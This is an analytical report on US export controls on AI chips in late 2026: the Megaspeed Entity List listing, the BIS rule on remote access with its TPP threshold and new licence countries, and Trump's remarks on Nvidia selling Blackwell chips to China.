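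On November 16, Trump said he did not plan to replace Lutnick and added, "He's done a very good job", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026). BIS filed its rule on remote access the same day. The rule tightened controls, which counts against the idea that he resisted every new limit, but BIS issued it when the department was already under heavy criticism.

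In their joint statement a day later, the Commerce and Justice departments credited the Megaspeed investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick. They also pointed out that prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases were 18 times as high as under President Joe Biden. These figures are a reasonable answer to the criticism that the administration does not enforce its rules, but they don't explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Adding a company to the list is a separate process that requires no criminal charge.

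### Bessent's questions for Nvidia

Bessent, meanwhile, had begun to direct his criticism at Nvidia. On Fox News on November 15, he asked whether the company had pursued "seemingly illicit sales" to lift its earnings, according to *Bessent Demands to Know If Nvidia Pressed 'Seemingly Illicit Sales'* (Camp, 2026).

Bessent went further in a CBS interview on November 22, the day before Nvidia reinstated Huang. He said the government still needed answers about how Nvidia chips had reached China, including whether "malicious actors down at the bottom of the company" were responsible for "noncompliance" with the controls. CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026) reported that he also suggested Alice Huang was "kind of a canard", apparently meaning that the attention paid to her was a distraction from the chips.

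His word "noncompliance" implies that somebody at Nvidia broke the rules. The joint statement five days earlier said only that criminal conduct by Megaspeed "may have occurred", and did not accuse Nvidia of anything. Bessent's question about the bottom of the company also left open the possibility that Huang and other senior managers knew nothing.

Bessent's new emphasis was consistent with his November 20 statement to CNBC that the existing restrictions were adequate. If the rules are adequate and chips still reach China, then either companies are breaking the rules or the government is not enforcing them. Bessent had focused on the government's enforcement on November 13, but on November 22 he was asking about violations by companies.

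### The listing of November 23

On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Fox Business and other news outlets reported it that afternoon. In the Fox Business article, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Revell (2026) linked the rule to the scandal. The Federal Register set publication for November 25.

The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Three of them have Megaspeed in their names. Because the rule on affiliates was suspended, BIS had to name each related company it wanted to cover. The licence requirement covers every item under the US export regulations, including items far less sensitive than AI chips, and BIS will presume denial.

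The committee listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not find that diversion had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a Reuters report cited by CNBC. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government was still investigating Megaspeed and that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

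The timing supports Bessent. BIS published the listing less than three weeks after the alleged confrontation, so the procedure did not require months. The committee also needed only a risk of diversion, and Commerce had been collecting evidence of one since 2024. Megaspeed had known the government was watching it since the inspectors arrived in June 2025, which weakens one possible reason to wait, that a listing would alert the company during the criminal investigation. That investigation was also still open when BIS finally listed the company.

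The effect of the delay is less certain. By the autumn of 2025, when officials reportedly began pressing Lutnick, Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. If Nvidia kept to that list, an earlier blacklisting would mainly have stopped resellers and other suppliers from selling to Megaspeed. It would not have taken away the chips Megaspeed already had.

### Lutnick's position in December

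Lutnick still held his post on December 5, but he was struggling to settle how he would testify to Congress. On December 2 he backed away from a scheduled Senate hearing on chip controls and agreed to testify in private instead, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing* (2026). The next day the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

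Lutnick had alienated lawmakers in both parties, according to a CNN report cited in Raw Story's *Trump's 'most disliked' Cabinet secretary in danger of losing last key ally* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *'Nobody likes Lutnik'*, some analysts saw the hearing as a test of whether he could keep his job and thought Trump's backing might depend on his performance. Senators could use the hearing to ask Lutnick whether any department formally proposed listing Megaspeed before November and, if so, what the committee's chair did with the proposal.

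## The November 16 rule on remote access to chips

BIS filed its rule on remote access a week before it put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The rule applies to any data centre outside the United States that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, whereas a listing cuts off only one named company. It also requires licences for chip shipments to five more countries and repeals most of a rule from the Biden years. The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order from Trump.

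### The gap in the earlier controls

The earlier controls applied to shipments. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, and from November 2023 they also needed one to send them to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. In 2025 it became unclear whether the second requirement still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved much of it to a different part of the regulations, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Exporters could easily conclude that they no longer needed a licence to supply, for example, Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia.

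A year later, on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never suspended the license requirement, because the requirement was older than that rule. It applied based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Exporters therefore have to trace a customer's ownership before shipping, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out, and cannot rely on an address in Singapore.

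Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. One anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described the guidance as an attempt to close an opening that the Commerce Department itself had created. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

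The controls still did not cover renting, so a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent could buy Blackwell chips and rent them all to Alibaba. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The January rule on H200 sales required exporters to list certain remote users, but only as a condition of selling chips to China.

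Some members of Congress thought that BIS needed new powers to close the gap. In January 2026 the House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The November rule regulates remote access indirectly, through BIS's existing control over the chips.

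### How section 744.24 works

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from certain countries. Because the licence covers moving the chip rather than renting out its computing power, BIS did not have to declare that renting is a form of exporting. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably without overturning it.

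The section covers the AI chips on the US control list, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers package with AI processors, if it is sold separately. BIS ignores a small share of American content in many foreign-made products, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply here, so a server that a Taiwanese firm builds around American chips is still controlled.

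The rule concerns customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the regulations' name for more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, so one in Norway falls under the section if it rents enough computing power to Tencent. Johnson's article describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but the country requirement applies to the customers.

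Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, if a new cloud company in Jakarta with no local customers ordered 2,000 chips and paid with money from a Chinese internet group, a supplier that asked no questions could not plead ignorance.

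The older requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies is stricter. Since the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, BIS can penalise an exporter for shipping the most powerful chips to such a company even if the exporter did not know who owned it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. A seller deceived by a customer may therefore be liable if the customer turns out to be Chinese-owned, but not if it turns out to be renting to Chinese companies.

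BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia. The rule therefore gives BIS control over large rentals, but officials could approve many of them without amending it.

The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social media company shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as training advanced AI models. But a customer can switch the same chips to training a language model, so the exemption depends on somebody checking what the customer runs.

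### The threshold, worked out in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which an operator calculates by adding up the TPP of the individual chips.

The regulations define the TPP of one chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of an AI model's calculations consist of these steps. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations.

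Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not count the shortcut, so it uses half that speed, or 1,979 trillion operations, which equals 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. The H200's TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. For the B200, the advertised 9,000 trillion operations become 4,500 trillion, or 2,250 trillion steps, and the TPP is 2 × 2,250 × 8 = 36,000.

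The AI Diffusion Rule offers a rough check on the first result. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule equated 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips. That works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Most chips below the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
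| H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 757 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333.33 | 333 | 42 |

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H200s to Chinese customers without a licence under section 744.24. Someone who mistakenly used Nvidia's advertised speeds would calculate a limit half as high.

The threshold is low by industry standards. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for Nvidia's sales, 758 H200s would cost about $23 million. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 chips directly to Alibaba, roughly a hundred times as many H200s as Alibaba can rent from one foreign site without a licence.

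Even so, a few hundred chips are enough to train a large model. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip with about the same TPP as the H200. That cluster totals about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold, but 757 H200s could have finished the same job in about five months at the same efficiency. TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can use them. A Chinese developer willing to wait could legally train a model of that size on one rented cluster, but not one that matches the leading models of 2026.

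### Linked data centres and changes of use

Section 744.24 adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites on a common network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a company rents 400 H200s to Tencent at a site in Singapore and another 400 across the border in Johor. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold on its own. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the company needs a licence.

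The rule is less clear about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. Its introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from the listed countries and in another to "companies". A site that rented 700 H200s each to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would be within a limit that applied to each customer, but far over one that applied to all three together. Morrison Foerster refers to companies, in the plural, when describing the threshold, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for such customers separate from the rest. A cautious operator would count all such customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

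The section also covers chips that stay where they are. Under US export regulations, a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country is a "transfer". Suppose an Indonesian operator bought 2,000 B200s in 2025 to serve local banks, the banks leave, and it now wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to ByteDance. The change of customer is a transfer, so the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter.

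The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so section 744.24 does not apply if a Chinese company then rents the chip. The House bill would control remote access itself, so it could cover such rentals. However, American officials can inspect a site in Texas and demand its records more easily than they can in Johor.

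### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Rubio currently holds both posts.

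Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement only, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it intends to rent chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

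The following examples show how the requirements fit together.

| Shipment | Licence before November 19 | Licence now |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s to Alibaba's own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian company with local customers | No | Yes, because of the destination |
| 1,000 B200s to an American company in Malaysia with local customers | No | No, if the exporter files reports |
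| 1,000 B200s to an American company in Malaysia that will rent them to Alibaba | No | Yes, because of the use |
| 1,000 B200s to a Japanese company in Japan that will rent them to Alibaba | No | Yes, because of the use |
| 300 B200s to the same Japanese company for the same purpose | No | No, because the total is below the threshold |

The middle column follows BIS's guidance and its opinions on cloud computing, and assumes that the exporter could rely on them.

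### Chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule

A smaller part of the rule concerns factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies. BIS already presumed that such a chip was a restricted AI chip unless the factory could show otherwise. The rule gives factories fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which exports need a licence. Without this change, a Chinese designer might have had powerful chips made abroad by presenting them as less sensitive ones.

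The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. That rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies were in the first tier, arms-embargoed countries and Macau were in the third, and all other countries were in the second. Each second-tier country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which it could double by giving Washington certain assurances. The Diffusion Rule also controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

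BIS had not enforced the rule, so the repeal lifts few restrictions in practice, but it does end the uncertainty that made the May guidance necessary. BIS kept two useful parts, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision that applies US controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That provision matters a great deal because TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan.

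The Trump administration rejected a worldwide licensing system and then restored part of it. All five countries in the new rule were in the second tier of the old one. They no longer have quotas, and their neighbours need no licence unless another rule requires one, but a Malaysian company that wants advanced chips again needs approval from the US government.

### When the rule applies

The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS had filed it three days earlier with that publication date, so officials could have noticed the conflict and delayed it. The timing is weak evidence that the administration meant to send Beijing a message, because rules are routinely published a few days after filing. The decision not to delay the rule is evidence against the idea that the administration froze every new control to protect the summit.

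Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective because an operator abroad will need new chips when its current ones become obsolete, even if it doesn't fear an American fine. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, under certain conditions.

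When Bessent told CNBC that remote access had been curtailed, the rule was one day old and existing services could continue without a licence for another 89 days.

BIS issued the rule in "interim final" form, so it became binding before the public could comment. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice, and that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS may change the rule in response, but would have only four weeks before the 90-day deadline.

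### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but BIS normally writes them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

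The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gave the department a larger role. Two people familiar with the process told the outlet that Commerce was finalising the rule, and the article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The accounts are compatible if the Treasury and the council drafted the text and Commerce prepared it for publication. The rule lists two BIS officials as contacts and amends BIS regulations, so companies have the same obligations whoever wrote it.

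BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It may have wanted the Treasury to take the blame for a rule that the chip industry would dislike, or the White House may have insisted on crediting the officials who had pushed for tighter controls. Agencies seldom announce that other departments wrote their rules. The statement also made the cabinet quarrel over Megaspeed harder to deny.

It also weakens Bessent's complaint that Commerce controlled the drafting. If the Treasury and the National Security Council could write a 132-page rule and have BIS issue it, they could probably have forced through a much shorter entry on the Entity List. But they may have gained that influence only in November, after the scandal had damaged Lutnick.

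### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises the main practical doubts about the rule, which concern enforcement, cost and the choice of countries. The administration has not answered them in detail, but the rule partly addresses each.

Enforcement is the most serious problem. Customs officers may find a smuggled chip at the border, but the evidence of a rental is mostly in the data centre's own records. A Chinese company can rent through a reseller or a front company with owners outside China. BIS anticipated this, so the rule covers indirect access and requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. But BIS still relies on them to investigate honestly, and some will lose business if they do.

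A customer can also stay under the threshold by dividing its orders. Ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 H200s to the same Chinese company without any of them exceeding it. This would not help much with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place, but it would suit running a finished model for millions of users, since each site can answer its own share of the requests. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use, although BIS says it wants to prevent both.

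The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, to put pressure on governments as well as companies. Possible penalties include restrictions on these countries' exports to the United States, a lower status in the export control system and Entity List designations for the companies involved. Singapore and Malaysia have a lot to lose, so the threat may persuade them to inspect data centres that American officials cannot easily enter. But they know that punishing them would also hurt Washington, which wants to keep them on its side against China.

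Under the rule, every supplier has to check its customers' ownership, and operators may have to separate their Chinese customers from the rest. In the five countries, a local company must also wait for a licence that its American competitor does not need. A bank in Jakarta that wants to rent computing power soon may choose the American company for that reason alone. One can defend the exemption on security grounds, because the US government has far more power over a company based in Seattle than over one based in Kuala Lumpur. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, and foreign governments will probably see it that way.

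The choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand is easy to explain, because the companies in the Megaspeed listing are all based there. The reason for including Indonesia and Brazil is less clear from the public record. Any such list also gives smugglers a reason to move to a country that is not on it. The commerce secretary's power to add countries is a sensible answer, but it works only if the department acts quickly. The department took more than a year to blacklist Megaspeed after first suspecting the company.

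Lawyers at Morrison Foerster have raised a different objection. They describe the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users as "significant but contestable". The operators have a good argument, because BIS had maintained since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. A company that relied on this could fairly complain if officials now treated its old contracts as violations.

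BIS could reply that the 2023 requirement applies to chips "for" a company headquartered in China, and the rule's introduction repeats that wording. Read broadly, this includes chips that a Malaysian operator bought specifically to serve a Chinese tenant, even though the tenant never owned them. The operator's reading seems more natural, because a new section on rentals would be largely unnecessary if the 2023 requirement already covered them. But that requirement can apply without proof of knowledge, so if BIS's reading prevailed, some companies could be liable for rentals they had reasonably believed to be legal.

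## What Trump said about chips and Nvidia in China

Trump reached Shenzhen two days after BIS filed its rule on remote access. During the trip he spoke about chips mainly on American television. Most importantly, he said Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. China's official account of his meeting with Xi mentions AI but not chips, export controls or Nvidia.

### Expectations before the meeting

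CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reported that the meeting would take place amid a widening scandal over American chips reaching China and a cabinet split over how to respond. Trump was the first US president to visit Shenzhen, according to The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026). The location was awkward because the city is home to Tencent and BYD, two of the companies that BIS had cleared to buy licensed American chips.

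Trade looked more urgent than espionage because the US-China trade truce was due to expire on January 10. In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of the Washington think tank CSIS said the "number one issue" was what it would take to extend the truce. He also thought the trade conflict had shifted from tariffs towards export controls, with the US limiting semiconductors and China limiting rare earths, the metals that chip and car makers need. If he was right, the leaders would find it hard to settle the trade conflict without eventually dealing with chips.

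### November 17: Nvidia's new board committee

Trump stopped in Manila on November 17, at the end of a summit of South-east Asian countries. That day he backed Nvidia's decision to set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Trump talks export controls, Nvidia on historic trip to the Far East* (Mack, 2026). Nvidia had announced the committee hours earlier.

The National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee is a permanent committee of three directors. Nvidia said in its announcement that the committee oversees the company's national security policies, export control compliance and trade risks. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Johnson is a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs who joined Nvidia's board only in July, according to *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's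 exit* (Stanciuc, 2026). She therefore had no part in the board's decisions while Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed.

The most useful change is probably that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive only on daily operations. An employee who has doubts about a customer can take them to directors even if the chief executive wants the sale. Colette Kress was interim chief executive when Nvidia announced the committee. Huang returned to the job six days later, which made an independent route to the board more valuable.

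The committee will meet at least once a quarter, sometimes without managers present, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. BIS approved 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD in the four months after it adopted its January rule. The committee cannot examine each sale at that pace, so Nvidia's staff will still do most of the checking. The committee also focuses mainly on the future, while Joon Kim, a former prosecutor, leads the board's investigation into what has already happened.

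Trump's support for the committee did not change the export rules. A board committee can make a company more careful about its customers, but it cannot grant a licence or track a chip after a reseller has passed it on. Trump endorsed Nvidia's own remedy two days after Treasury Secretary Bessent asked on television whether the company had pursued illicit sales, and before Bessent had an answer.

### November 18: dinner with Xi and the Fox News interview

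Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on November 18. He had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That evening the two attended a welcome banquet for the APEC leaders.

Trump described their dinner conversation to Laura Ingraham of Fox News. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release, says the interview aired live from Shenzhen on the evening of November 18. Evening in the United States was already the morning of November 19 in China, so Trump was talking about the previous night's dinner and had not yet held his formal meeting with Xi.

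Trump told Ingraham that he and Xi had talked about AI. "We spoke the whole evening," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said of Huang's case, "We did not discuss it", then said he might have mentioned it "just briefly" because it was "such a tragedy". He also said he had not heard that Alice Huang was a spy.

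In the Ingraham interview, Trump also said that in two or three years, "if I were here", he would tell Nvidia, "go ahead. You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else". ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) quotes him adding that Nvidia was already working on a chip that would supersede Blackwell.

### How a moving limit would work

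Trump was describing a limit that rises over time. Under such a limit, China may buy an older generation of chips once American companies have something better, but China stays behind because Nvidia keeps improving its products. A fixed limit keeps every chip above a set level of performance out of China, however old the chip becomes.

The difference grows with each generation. The H200, the best chip that China may buy today, has about 44 per cent of the B200's TPP. If Nvidia's next chip improved on the B200 by the same factor, it would have a TPP of about 82,000.

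| Policy | Best chip China may buy | Its power compared with the new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit at the H200 | H200 (15,832) | 19% |
| Moving limit, one generation behind | B200 (36,000) | 44% |

If Nvidia kept up that rate of progress, a moving limit would keep China at 44 per cent, while a fixed limit would leave it at 19 per cent after one more generation and about 8 per cent after two.

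These percentages compare single chips, but a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so the number of chips that BIS allows matters as much as their generation. The January rule caps a chip's exports to China at half of its American shipments. If BIS applied that cap to Blackwell in 2028, the cap would be based on about four years of sales. If Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell chips to American customers by then, it could send three million to China, more than three times the number of chips of all kinds that BIS had approved by May 2026.

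Trump had already loosened the limit once, in December 2025, when he allowed sales of the H200. That chip was then less than two years old, and Blackwell had replaced it as Nvidia's leading product. His timetable for Blackwell is slower. The first Blackwell chips reached customers around the end of 2024, so they will have been on the market for almost four years by November 2028.

His remark alone could not change the limit. The B200 exceeds the January rule's limits for case-by-case review, so BIS would have to either raise them or approve sales despite its presumption of denial.

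Trump may not be in office to ask for this, as he acknowledged by saying "If I were here." The period he named, two to three years after the interview, runs from November 2028 to November 2029, and his term ends on January 20, 2029. His successor would be in office for most of that period and would not be bound by what Trump said on Fox News.

### Was this a change of position?

In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Trump said that the United States would not let anybody else have the most advanced chips. Reporters understood this to cover Blackwell, then Nvidia's best chip.

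The two statements are compatible if "most advanced" means whatever is best at the time. Blackwell was the best chip in 2025 but will not be by 2028. But a listener in 2025 could reasonably have understood the first statement as a ban on a particular chip, and the second showed that the ban had an end date. Taken literally, the 2025 statement was never American policy. Until this November, Nvidia could ship Blackwell chips to a Malaysian company with local customers without a licence, and it can still ship them to a similar company in Japan.

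Trump has been more consistent about whether Nvidia can sell Blackwell chips to China now. On November 23 he told Eamon Javers of CNBC that Huang "wouldn't be allowed" to sell them there, according to ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). When reporters at the White House asked on November 29 whether China should have access to the chips, he replied, "No, not to Blackwell," according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026).

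In the same exchange, Trump said that Nvidia had two new chips coming "fairly soon" that would make Blackwell obsolete. He has not explained whether their arrival would be enough to allow Blackwell sales to China, which could then begin well before 2028, or whether China would also have to wait two or three years.

### Arguments for and against a moving limit

Lutnick made the case for a moving limit in July 2025, while defending sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, on CNBC. He argued that Chinese companies could build their own chips, so the United States should stay a step ahead of what they could make to keep them buying American ones. A fixed limit stops working once Chinese manufacturers can match the best chip Washington allows. Chinese customers then have little reason to buy the American chip, and Nvidia loses the market without any gain to American security.

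In Lutnick's argument, however, the limit depends on what China can build, while Trump tied it to what Nvidia has released. The two approaches give similar results only if Chinese chipmakers improve about as fast as Nvidia. If they fall further behind, Trump's approach, unlike Lutnick's, would let China buy chips far better than any it could make.

How far behind they are is therefore crucial, and Trump has given very different estimates. In his CNBC interview he said he used to hear that Blackwell was ten years ahead, then added, "I don't know what it is. Maybe 2, 3, 4 years". Six days later he told reporters that the United States was ten years ahead. If the lead is two years, China could have a chip like Blackwell by the end of 2028, and selling it Blackwell would mostly take business from Chinese manufacturers. If the lead is ten years, the sale is much harder to defend, because it would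 give China chips that it could not otherwise make until 2036.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the best-known case against a moving limit in a speech in September 2022. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it needed "as large of a lead as possible". The following month, BIS issued the first major chip controls, with fixed performance limits so that the gap would widen as American chips improved.

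Sullivan's approach also accounts for how companies use chips. Older chips can still train models after new ones appear, and a Chinese company that buys Blackwell chips in 2028 would add them to the H200s it already has. China's total computing power might therefore grow quickly even if the United States keeps the better chip in every generation. Supporters of sales can answer that China will add computing power anyway, from its own factories, and that American suppliers might as well earn the money. This argument holds only if Chinese factories can produce enough chips.

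Many members of Congress are closer to Sullivan's view. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reported the remark alongside the progress of the AI Overwatch Act, the chip export bill that Mast's committee advanced in January. By the time Trump spoke, the bill had become part of negotiations over the annual defence package. If Congress writes its own restrictions into law, a president will need more than a new BIS rule to allow Blackwell sales to China.

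Sales also depend on Beijing, which has kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland while it builds up its own chip industry, so it might also resist an American offer of Blackwell chips in 2028. Trump told CNBC that the H200 was "semi-obsolete" and had "not even a big market". Prices and orders in China suggest that he underestimated demand, but his remark does little to support a policy of selling China older chips.

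### November 19: the meeting with Xi

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September.

Trump and Xi were friendly in public. Ng quotes Trump assuring Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while both remain in power. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran and the flow of energy through the Strait of Hormuz. He also praised the Board of Trade, which the two governments created after their May summit, and said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers.

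George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to start with farm trade because it was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls. This is a plausible reason for leaving chips out of the public remarks, especially as Republicans had just lost the midterm elections and could use good news for farm states.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is China's official summary of the meeting. It reports one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi also asked the two sides to communicate more on trade and "address each other's concerns". He raised Taiwan and praised cooperation against drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud.

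Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The readout does not mention chips, export controls, Nvidia or Huang. Xi may have meant the chip controls when he spoke of "concerns", since Chinese officials have complained about the controls for years, but he could equally have meant tariffs or Taiwan.

The White House published its version the next day in a fact sheet, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). The fact sheet covers the whole four-day trip, including the Philippines, and presents it as a success for Trump's "America First" agenda. Because such a document is meant to list the president's achievements, it is a weaker record of a conversation than a readout.

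Trump and Xi also held talks with Russian President Vladimir Putin. According to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), the three reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over trade, Ukraine and Iran.

### The trade truce

The truce dates from the previous year's APEC summit in South Korea. Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying American soybeans and pause its controls on rare earths. Ganglani explains that both sides also suspended some export controls. In September 2026, Bessent announced that the two sides had extended the truce until January 10, 2027.

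The Shenzhen meeting did not change that date. China's readout does not mention the truce. On November 20, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw an unfinished tariff deal and the new American chip restrictions as tests of the improved relationship. Before the meeting, Kennedy said the two governments might negotiate right up to the deadline. Trump and Xi have another chance to talk in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

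China is suspending a 24 per cent tariff on American goods for two months from November 10, while keeping a separate 10 per cent tariff, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026). BIS has suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies until January 10, when China's suspension also ends. If the truce lapses, Washington could bring that rule back and extend its restrictions to many more Chinese-owned firms without naming each one.

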